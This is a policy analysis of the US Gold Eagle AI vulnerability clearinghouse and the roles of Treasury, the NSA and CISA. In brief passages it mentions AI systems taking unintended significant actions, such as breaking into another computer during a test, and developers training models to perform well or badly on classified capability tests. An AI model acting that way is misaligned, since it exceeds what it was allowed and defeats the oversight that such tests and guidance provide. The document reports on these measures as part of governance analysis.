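On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large banks at Treasury's headquarters. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Bessent had gone through the cyber risks with the bank heads, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

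Most other details of the meeting come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites them as saying that Bessent and Powell had summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank had access to the model as a partner in Project Glasswing.

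*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said financial institutions had already been warning that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. These warnings led Bessent to seek a larger part in AI policy. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy".

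*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) gives a less friendly account of Bessent's rise. Its anonymous sources, including two senior officials, described tension between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly to the risks to infrastructure and the financial system, and the two disagreed over who was responsible for what.

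The number of sources makes the dispute over pace and responsibilities credible, but that doesn't prove Bessent won the clearinghouse through it. The two men also wanted the same order. After Trump postponed it in May, both belonged to a group led by White House chief of staff Susie Wiles that tried to revive it, according to unnamed aides in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*.

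Outside analysts have also pointed to Bessent. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) found it unclear why Treasury should run the clearinghouse rather than CISA or NIST, and suggested that Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos might be the reason. CSIS thought the choice probably acknowledged his work with industry and AI developers. These are inferences from public events, but they fit the on-record evidence. Bessent held the bank meeting on the day of the Mythos announcement and later claimed a leading role in the policy.

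### The May draft and the June order

Treasury already had the lead before the order collapsed on 21 May. The draft that Politico published gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, working with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) notes that the draft did not explain why Treasury was involved. If Mythos prompted the clearinghouse, officials probably chose Treasury in the six weeks between the bank meeting and the planned signing.

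Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the security company HackerOne, wrote that the clearinghouse resembled an AI information-sharing centre that the White House had recommended earlier in its AI Action Plan. That recommendation helps to explain why the administration wanted a clearinghouse, but not why it chose Treasury to run it.

The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Axios' unnamed sources said Sacks "hated" the order. Trump said on the record that he disliked parts of it and thought it "could have been a blocker", Seddiq (2026) reported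 in *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*.

Most of the reported objections concerned the draft's provision for government access to new AI models up to 90 days before their release to other trusted partners. An unnamed source in the technology industry also questioned Treasury's role, telling Axios that its "substantive expertise in this area" was unclear, since CISA and NIST usually led such work.

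Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials to be consulted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source who credited Sacks with the shorter period. Treasury kept the clearinghouse, so the people with enough influence to stop the order either did not mind who ran the clearinghouse or failed to change Trump's mind.

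Bessent described the changes differently. On 3 June he told Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that the only difference between the drafts was that the deadline for creating the clearinghouse had been cut from 90 days to 30. But the leaked draft already set that deadline at 30 days, so Bessent may have confused the deadline with the access period or had an older draft in mind. Warner recalled a draft that went beyond voluntary participation, which the leaked one did not. They may each have seen an earlier version, which could show when Treasury first got the job.

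### Treasury's work with the banks

As the sector risk management agency for finance, Treasury already worked on security with banks, which were likely users of Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive gives large banks' early use of Mythos as a reason for the arrangement. Bessent could ask them what the model had found and how much work the repairs would take. *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), a post on the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, interprets Bessent's launch statement as a sign that the administration expected finance to be among the main beneficiaries.

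This would justify Treasury leading a clearinghouse for banks, but Gold Eagle covers every sector, and Treasury has no standing security role with hospitals, water companies or power stations. CISA does work across sectors. Mullin made this point before defending Treasury's lead, telling McCaul that CISA "interacts with just about every other agency". Besides banks, the early users of Mythos included Amazon and Apple, which had access through Project Glasswing and make software that other industries depend on.

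Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that "the rest of industry can learn from them," an argument that could connect banking to the other sectors. Some of what banks learn should help others, such as how to test a patch quickly before installing it on thousands of machines. But a rural hospital with one technician can't copy a large bank's security department. It needs someone to tell it which patch to install first, and CISA already does that kind of work.

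### Risk to the wider economy

Officials may also have seen AI-found flaws as a systemic risk, meaning that one failure could spread and damage the whole financial system or the economy. Because banks share software, an attacker with one working exploit could hit many of them before any had installed a patch.

A long outage of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for sending money instantly, would soon affect companies outside finance that were waiting to be paid. Banks and Treasury both use it. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in total, according to Mueller. A few private alternatives exist, but they could not handle all of the traffic. Banks, Treasury and the Federal Reserve have spent years developing other ways to move money during such an outage.

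This worry appears to have shaped the April meeting. Regulators class all the banks there as systemically important, and some of the anonymous sources told Bloomberg Government that Powell's presence was a sign of concern about systemic risk. They contrasted this with the administration's separate legal fight with Anthropic. Bessent made his clearest public link between AI and Treasury's economic duties in June, when he told the Economic Club that he thought about AI every day because of the financial system and Treasury's "responsibility of guiding the American economy".

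Bessent's Senate testimony is weaker evidence. He said the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, and described bringing AI executives together with leaders of the largest banks. But his exchange with Warner was mainly about whether companies should have to take part, which is a separate question from who runs the clearinghouse. Warner wanted binding duties for companies because he thought a voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk.

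In his July launch statement, Bessent promised to protect financial institutions and "the integrity of the U.S. financial system", but did not say why flaws in other sectors should come under Treasury. His statement is as consistent with Treasury's ordinary duty to banks as with a concern for the economy. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Treasury's lead role suggested the administration saw "an economic and systemic-risk coordination problem". This is plausible, but Krell was inferring the motive from the choice of Treasury.

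Systemic risk is a better argument than sector expertise for giving Treasury authority beyond finance, because it concerns damage that spreads from one industry to another. But it does not explain why Treasury should lead much of the clearinghouse's work. Gold Eagle is also supposed to deal with flaws that could endanger a town without threatening the economy, such as one in a water plant's control screen.

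### Gaps at the other agencies

Treasury may also have been given the lead because other agencies could not take it on. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the order seems to rely on Treasury to fill a "leadership vacuum". CISA had lost about a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed director, and the NSA had lost leaders in a political purge in 2025.

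Other departments showed little interest in the order. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the Pentagon had played a minor role in the drafting and cared more about getting early access to new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also played a small part, partly because his department already had early access through its own testing programme.

CISA's lack of influence explains the decision better than its shortage of staff. If officials had thought CISA was too weak for new work, they would probably not have used the same order to tell it to issue binding directives by 2 July and to give it a share in designing the model tests. Bessent is a Cabinet secretary who was helping to shape the order, while CISA is an agency inside a department whose secretary did not publicly contest the choice. Mullin told McCaul that he was "very comfortable" with Bessent leading.

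Treasury also had staffing troubles. NOTUS's *Nearly Half of Trump's Treasury Appointees Have Left* describes the departures, and Bessent had been one of seven acting heads of the IRS in a single year. Departures among political appointees are little evidence of the state of the department's technical staff, but they make it hard to argue that Treasury had spare management capacity.

### Expertise, mission and trust

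The Brennan Center accepts that Treasury knows the threats to banks but says it lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's work on AI risks. CSIS notes that the specialists are only consulted. It also thinks the order reflects a continuing contest over which agencies lead, and warns that this contest could hurt how they carry out the order.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, is more concerned about trust. People who report flaws hand over information that could do great harm if it leaked, and they need to trust the recipient to handle it well and get the flaw fixed. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that Treasury lacks both the relationships that CERT/CC and CISA have with researchers and "the coordination mission".

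The best reply is that Treasury can lead the clearinghouse by bringing people together, while the technical work stays with Carnegie Mellon's institute and CISA. The May draft divided the work similarly. According to CyberScoop, the NSA would evaluate AI models while Treasury set up information sharing between AI companies and critical infrastructure defenders. Treasury does not need to know how to reproduce a memory error to persuade a bank to report one, and the April meeting showed that Bessent could gather senior bankers at short notice.

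This reply answers much of the objection about expertise, but only if Treasury listens to the specialists, which the order does not require. It also partly answers Moussouris's point about trust, because a researcher who reports the libframe flaw may deal only with a coordinator at CERT/CC, not with Treasury. But Treasury's convening power is greatest with banks, and the people whose cooperation matters most for that flaw are two volunteers who have no reason to respond to the Treasury Secretary.

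The reply is weakest against the objection about mission. If engineers had time to help with only one of two urgent flaws, one in payment software and one in the controls of water plants, water companies could reasonably worry about Treasury's choice. Treasury has a standing duty to the financial sector and none to the water industry. ClearanceJobs also points out that policy coordination and the repair of vulnerabilities "move at very different speeds", so a leader far from the technical work might slow it down.

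The government already had a National Cyber Director whose job was to coordinate cyber policy, so the need for a convener does not explain why it had to be Treasury. Bessent's reported impatience with Cairncross, the director, is a likely reason for not using that office, but the reports of it rely on anonymous accounts.

The June order describes a clearinghouse that covers all sectors and includes technical work from scanning to patching. On balance, the critics have the stronger case against Treasury leading it. The case for Treasury is better if its job is mainly to recruit companies and keep senior officials interested while CISA and CERT/CC handle the reports.

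### Treasury's own security record

On 24 November 2026 Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to a small part of its systems. FinCEN took some systems offline and extended filing deadlines for companies, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). The FBI and CISA joined the investigation. By the next day investigators had found no evidence that anyone had breached the databases of banks' reports and company ownership records.

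Intruders had also broken into Treasury systems in 2024 and 2025, and American officials blamed Chinese state-backed groups. The 2024 attackers reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, and her deputy, Adewale Adeyemo. Three incidents in three years raise questions about how well the department protects sensitive information, especially since a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to the same kind of attacker.

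Treasury's security incidents do not show that it is worse at security than the agencies that might have led instead. The departments of Defense, Justice, Transportation and Agriculture all suffered breaches or outages from cyberattacks in 2026. The CIA and at least two other spy agencies reportedly had breaches that came to light on the same day as FinCEN's. The FinCEN incident has little direct bearing on the safety of Gold Eagle's reports. The platforms the government has described for handling those reports belong to Carnegie Mellon's institute and CISA, and there is no public evidence that the intruder reached either.

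The breach has still had political effects. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 1 December, Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, used it to question how seriously the administration's financial regulators took cyber threats. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026), Waters blamed a rollback of guardrails, among other causes, and promised that in January Congress would stop ignoring the problem.

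## What the NSA and the Department of War contribute

The Department of War's role in Gold Eagle is the least documented of the three departments'. The June order requires Treasury to consult the NSA, but officials do not appear to have described any specific job that the NSA or the rest of the department does for the clearinghouse. Most accounts of their contribution are inferred from their other work.

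### What the public record establishes

In its July release, the White House credited the Department of War and the other departments with working with industry to detect exploits faster and plan a quicker response to flaws. The other firm evidence of its role is the consultation clause in the order and the department's sponsorship of Carnegie Mellon's institute. NSA analysts may well help check or rank reports, since few government offices have people with the right skills. But the government engineers working on flaws in July could equally have come from CISA or elsewhere.

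Secretary of War Pete Hegseth suggested a larger role at the launch. "We are bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain," he said, and he called Gold Eagle "the vanguard of America's cyber defense." The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* described the language as unusually martial. But the work he described was defensive, consisting of patching flaws and protecting infrastructure at home. He named no unit or task, and the order gives his department no command over the companies.

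The phrase is best read as a promise of urgency, but it could deter some of the many open-source maintainers and bug hunters who live outside the United States. They may not want to share details of an unpatched flaw with a programme that an American defence secretary describes in terms of war.

### Why the order goes through the NSA

The order could have had another part of the Department of War, such as the chief information officer, advise Treasury. Trump picked Kirsten Davies, who then held that post, as National Cyber Director.

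The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed ten days after the order, helps to explain the choice. It gives the department two seats on the committee that governs national security systems. The secretary acts through the chief information officer, while the NSA director sits separately as National Manager, with duties covering these systems across the government. A clearinghouse for flaws in everyone's software is closer to the NSA director's work.

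The National Manager can issue an emergency directive requiring any agency to protect a national security system from a serious threat. The committee now issues other binding directives. If the libframe flaw were found in a classified system at Treasury, the NSA director could order Treasury to deal with it, even though Treasury leads Gold Eagle.

The memorandum also lets the director work with CISA, NIST, companies and academics to protect national security systems. These systems contain a lot of ordinary commercial and open-source software, so the provision plausibly lets the NSA help Gold Eagle without new powers.

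### What the NSA could add

The NSA's most distinctive asset is its knowledge of foreign attackers. In October, for example, it joined the FBI and others in an advisory on how attackers linked to the Chinese government combine automated and manual methods to steal sensitive data. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was testing malformed image files against water plants, Gold Eagle could move the libframe flaw to the top of its list, even if nobody had yet seen an attack in the United States.

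Such intelligence is often hard to share, because revealing what the NSA knows can reveal how it found out. The NSA could instead recommend a higher rank without giving a reason. That would protect the source, but maintainers and operators would have to trust the ranking without knowing the reason for it.

The agency also has a large technical staff. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency able to test the strongest AI models by attacking them as an adversary would. This is probably too strong, since the Commerce Department has its own testing programme. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound, and the agency already runs a centre that evaluates the security of classified systems. People with those skills could help with the slow part of validation, working out whether an attacker could use a flaw.

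The NSA also has some experience of helping private companies with limited resources, because its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers free security services to defence contractors. However, most rural hospitals and local utilities are not defence contractors, and CISA knows them better.

### Tests of AI models and the memorandum of 5 June

The NSA has much more authority over the testing of AI models than over the clearinghouse. Under section 3 of the June order, it works with Treasury and CISA to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and its director alone makes the decision on covered frontier models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) interprets this as deciding which models meet the threshold. The order's text more directly describes setting the threshold, but whoever sets it largely determines which models are covered.

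The order does not explain why the tests are classified. One likely reason is that developers could train a model to do well or badly on published tests. Another is that publishing the tests would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the United States most.

The tests also affect Gold Eagle indirectly. Trusted partners with early access to a covered model can use it to look for flaws in their own software. The NSA's decision therefore influences who can send the clearinghouse reports of flaws found with the newest models.

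The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could miss important models if developers declined to join or if the NSA defined the category narrowly. It added that companies that join may face more probing questions about how they design and train their models.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the NSA further tasks with other agencies. It specifically assigns the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. A main concern is malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The partners may share intelligence about attackers, test models together, vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres.

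| Task | Source | Due in 2026 | Progress known by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' cyber abilities | June order | 1 August | Completion unclear |
| Decide the threshold for covered frontier models | June order | 1 August | Threshold not public |
| Form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Leading AI companies share some findings with the NSA; formal partnerships unclear |
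| Start exchanges of AI data and models among national security agencies | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Unclear |
| Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with basic security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Strategy unclear; related guidance appeared on 20 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review the methods before any publication |

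The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center issued the October guidance with CISA, NIST and others. The centre appears to be the AI Security Center under a new name, since an NSA web page from around the end of September still used the old one. The guidance gives organisations ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI system takes significant actions its user did not intend, such as breaking into another computer during a test. It shows that the centre is active and working with CISA, but it completes none of the tasks in the table.

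VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He names neither his sources nor the models. If this is right, the testing has become stricter than the voluntary scheme in the order, and any power to block a model would have to come from another law or from the company's agreement.

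### The NSA's two missions

The NSA's defensive work conflicts with its spying when Americans and foreign targets use the same software, as they usually do.

Suppose the NSA finds the libframe flaw before anyone else. A foreign ministry uses the library, so NSA operators could send it a malformed image, take control of a computer and read its files. American hospitals and banks use the library too. If the NSA tells the two volunteers who maintain the library, they can write a patch that protects the hospitals and banks, but the ministry can install it too. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy on the ministry, but the hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

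The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years through an exploit called EternalBlue. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and the next month attackers used it in WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals and many other places. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

A clearinghouse adds another problem because it collects reports of flaws that other people have found. An intelligence agency with access to those reports would learn about each flaw before a patch existed. It could exploit the flaw in the meantime, or argue for a low rank or a later publication date to gain more time.

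There are reasons to doubt that the NSA would often use reported flaws for spying. It can search for flaws itself with the same AI models, and a flaw already on its way to the maintainer is a poor basis for a long spying operation. Getting caught would also badly damage Gold Eagle. But people who report flaws cannot check how the NSA behaves, so they need a rule they can rely on.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

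The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017, before CISA existed.

When an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, it submits the flaw. The NSA acts as the secretariat and circulates the submission to the other agencies. Those with an interest then recommend disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. They consider how widely people use the affected product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it would be for intelligence.

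If they disagree, the case goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The charter mostly leaves out flaws that outsiders report. It exempts flaws that security researchers find and that are meant to be disclosed quickly. It also counts a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker knows about it. If the researcher in Poland reported the libframe flaw so that the volunteers could fix it, the board should not vote on keeping it secret.

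It is less clear whether the process covers other reports that Gold Eagle might handle. A flaw that government engineers found with Mythos would seem to meet the test for entry. A bank that submits hundreds of flaws found by AI wants them fixed, but it is not obviously a security researcher.

The exemption also covers only the board's decision, not which officials may read a report while the maintainers work on a patch. A public rule barring the NSA's intelligence staff from reading reports of unpatched vulnerabilities would address the conflict more directly than the charter does.

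### The case for joint work and researchers' doubts

The White House argues that by working together, government and industry can find risks, avoid repeating each other's scans and get useful warnings to both federal agencies and private companies. Warnings are the strongest reason to include the NSA. A foreign group may use one flaw against a military network and a power company in the same week, and an agency that sees only one attack may underestimate the danger.

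K&L Gates noted in July that guidance on confidentiality was missing, and researchers have other reasons to hesitate too. Federal law limits some sharing with the military, but a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to know how those limits apply to Gold Eagle.

In 2013 NIST advised people to stop using a random-number generator it had standardised, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that many cryptographers still regard the NSA as a malicious actor. But he also found that the NSA gave the most useful technical information when officials announced new encryption weaknesses in December. Researchers can reasonably value the NSA's advice and still not want it to see the unpublished flaws they have found.

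### The request to pause cryptography research

The December announcement began with work at Anthropic and OpenAI. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the government.

On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced the discoveries without naming the affected systems. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged owners of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

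The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two anonymous sources who said Google had also paused, one of whom said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

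In their statement, the companies say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and have restricted access to the findings, but they do not mention a pause. They also endorse the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more supportive of the government. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and who sees the results. The government's influence over disclosure is therefore on the record, but the evidence for the pause comes mainly from anonymous sources.

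According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limiting what the companies' customers can do, and insisting on seeing important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or which agency would enforce them. Companies and independent experts say such controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

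These discoveries differ from the flaws Gold Eagle usually handles, because no single maintainer can patch a weakness in mathematics. Still, the companies took them to the NSA and to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and their statement does not mention Gold Eagle. Treasury did not join the 2 December announcement, although banks depend on encryption. AI companies already deal directly with the NSA on at least some of the most serious findings. A right to see findings first would strengthen the NSA's position, and it is the agency with the clearest interest in keeping some of them secret.

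## What CISA keeps and what it has lost

CISA's duties come from statutes, so Trump could not remove them with the June order. But since early 2025 the agency has had to carry them out with about a third fewer staff, a smaller budget and no permanent director. Most of these losses came before anyone in the administration had proposed Gold Eagle.

### The duties Congress gave CISA

Congress created CISA in 2018 from an older office in the Department of Homeland Security. Its main statute, 6 U.S.C. 652, makes the director responsible for helping secure civilian federal networks and coordinating a national effort to protect critical infrastructure. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Garbarino Calls for Swift Confirmation of CISA Director Nominee Sean Plankey* (2025) describes the agency's "statutory mission" in the same two parts.

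The law gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the power to issue orders about federal networks. OMB sets security policy for civilian agencies, and the Secretary oversees how they apply it. For infrastructure, CISA mostly has to persuade. It works with companies, states and the sector risk management agencies, each of which handles its own industry. If banks and water plants use the same vulnerable program, CISA should make sure both hear about it.

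CISA's authority over disclosure is looser. Under 6 U.S.C. 659(n), the department "may" develop procedures with industry for coordinating disclosures but is not required to, so a future director could shrink the programme without breaking that law. The 2015 information-sharing act gives the department a separate role in receiving reports from companies.

Gold Eagle overlaps most with CISA's disclosure work and, because it serves every industry, with its coordination across sectors. It hardly affects the protection of civilian federal networks, where the June order left CISA in charge.

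### Staff, budget and partnerships

In spring 2025 the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, officials were also reportedly finalising plans to cut about 1,300 people. The Department of Homeland Security had already laid off roughly 130 CISA workers in mid-February.

The losses since then appear to be large, but smaller than planned. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026 that CISA had lost 1,000 people and $385 million.

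Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that more than a thousand people had left CISA, including key experts on AI security. Several other accounts say the agency lost about a third of its workforce. Together, these figures imply that it had a little over 3,000 employees at the start of 2025 and a little over 2,000 after the cuts.

The budget figure is less certain, because Slotkin gave it in a question and it is unclear which years it covers. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that in early November CISA was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Congress had therefore not yet settled CISA's full-year budget.

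The administration also closed two bodies that had connected the government with outside experts and companies. On 20 January 2025, as part of a campaign against the "misuse of resources", the Department of Homeland Security ended the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had studied major cyber incidents since 2022. In March 2025 the administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which for nearly two decades had given companies and officials a legal framework for discussing security in private.

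Losing CIPAC matters more for Gold Eagle. A water company might need to tell officials which of its plants cannot install the libframe patch, but would not want that list made public. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* describes an autumn 2025 study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a foreign policy think tank. The study found that infrastructure operators had scaled back contact with the government because they feared this kind of exposure. Officials have planned a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, but in November 2026 Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat due to chair the House Committee on Homeland Security, was still promising to make sure it was "eventually up and running".

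The administration said it was returning CISA to its proper job. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in April 2025 that the agency would concentrate on threats to infrastructure, particularly from China. She said its work against disinformation had made it a "Ministry of Truth". In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told a House hearing that the agency was "rescoping" its existing work and planned no reorganisation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, S&T* (2026).

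Trump also had a personal grievance, because CISA had helped to debunk his false claims that the 2020 election was rigged.

These reasons can explain why the administration ended the disinformation work, but not why it closed CIPAC or let AI security specialists go. CIPAC and the specialists both served the infrastructure mission that Noem wanted to strengthen.

By mid-2026 Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, had told a House subcommittee that "we don't have the personnel". The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* reports that Mullin wanted about 600 new hires and thought rebuilding would "probably" take a year. He did not want to replace everyone who had left. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said hiring had begun and expected about 300 new people in the following months.

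### The search for a director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump nominated Sean Plankey that March, and the Senate homeland security committee approved him 9 to 6 in July. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, slowed the nomination with a hold, a senator's notice that he will object to a quick vote. The full Senate had not confirmed Plankey by the end of the year. MeriTalk's *Trump Renominates Sean Plankey for CISA Chief* reported that Trump nominated him again in January 2026, but Plankey later withdrew. Andersen has been acting director since February.

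On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, Mullin told lawmakers that a new nominee was coming soon. In November, Trump chose Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir.

LoSapio told senators that CISA was "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He promised to study the gaps the cuts had left and report back to the committee. He did not say CISA needed more money, but said he would ask for it if his analysis showed a need. *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) found that he offered little detail about how he would run the agency.

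LoSapio also denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Wyden and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, then planned holds on his nomination. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that the planned holds made it harder to confirm him before Democrats take over the Senate in January.

The vacancy slows CISA's recovery, because Mullin wanted the new director in place before most of the hiring began. It also weakens CISA in dealings with a Treasury Secretary who has the president's attention. But an acting director can still use the agency's legal powers, and CISA issued its most important directive of the year with Andersen in charge.

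### Binding directives

CISA published Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the June order and about three weeks before the deadline for such directives. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, said it "expedites and prioritizes the cyber defense of civilian federal government information systems". That is almost exactly the wording of section 2(c) of the order.

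According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies must comply under title 44 of the US Code. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It tells agencies to judge the urgency of each flaw with four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue?
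- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker get partial or total control of the system?

According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Butera said agencies must patch a flaw within three days if it has three or more of the dangerous attributes. CISA found that only 1 percent of agencies' vulnerabilities fell into this category and that more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update.

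Suppose a civilian agency's public website uses libframe to process uploaded photographs. Anyone can reach the site, an attacker can automate the attack, and a malicious image gives the attacker total control of the server. Under Butera's rule, the agency would have three days to install the patch, even if nobody had used the flaw yet. An office computer that outsiders cannot reach would meet only two of the criteria, so the agency would have longer to patch it.

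CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE number. Agencies only have to work out whether the public can reach their own systems. CISA's answers therefore largely determine the federal deadlines, whatever priority Gold Eagle gives a flaw.

The directive also affects some private companies. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, responded with new rules on finding, assessing and reporting flaws. It made them mandatory from 7 December, 180 days after CISA issued the directive (FedRAMP, 2026).

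CISA can only make recommendations outside the civilian government. Butera "strongly encouraged" states and infrastructure operators to follow the same approach, and hoped that military organisations would too. A hospital or water company can ignore CISA's advice, just as it can ignore Gold Eagle's.

Section 2(c) also directed CISA to widen access to defensive tools. In early June, Andersen promised that CISA would give its federal partners access to an AI platform within days.

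### Disclosure work after the launch

CISA also kept its disclosure programme. Jamison reported that CISA's August fact sheet described VINCE as the agency's primary tool for coordinated disclosure. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the fact sheet said the software would "amplify" CISA's ability to sort the reports arriving in VINCE. That would put CISA's own staff among the main users of Gold Eagle.

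CISA also continued to advise software companies on disclosure. On 15 July, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the NSA and foreign partners issued guidance for companies that want to work with outside security researchers. Its main recommendations are that a company accept reports of flaws from the public, publish a policy explaining how to submit them, and let researchers test a broad range of its products (NSA, 2026).

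The guidance also covers companies that do not want to run a whole programme themselves. They can use an intermediary, such as an independent coordinator or a national response team, to deal with researchers. CERT/CC and CISA already do this kind of work.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls the guidance "CISA-led", and Treasury is not among the organisations that issued it. CISA was therefore still the main agency speaking publicly for the government on how disclosure should work, even in the week when the White House launched a disclosure project under Treasury. But the guidance is only advice, and CISA could have prepared it long before the launch, so it is weak evidence of who controls Gold Eagle.

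### Contributor or operator

The administration may have demoted CISA from coordinator to contributor. The June order supports this reading, because it gave CISA only a right to be consulted on work close to its own statutory duties. In early June, Andersen likewise said that CISA would help Treasury set up the clearinghouse. CISA also lost one of its main ways of bringing companies together when CIPAC ended.

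Andersen did not present this as a demotion, saying anyone could search for CISA's name and find it "all over that executive order". That is true of the order as a whole, but its text on the clearinghouse puts Treasury first.

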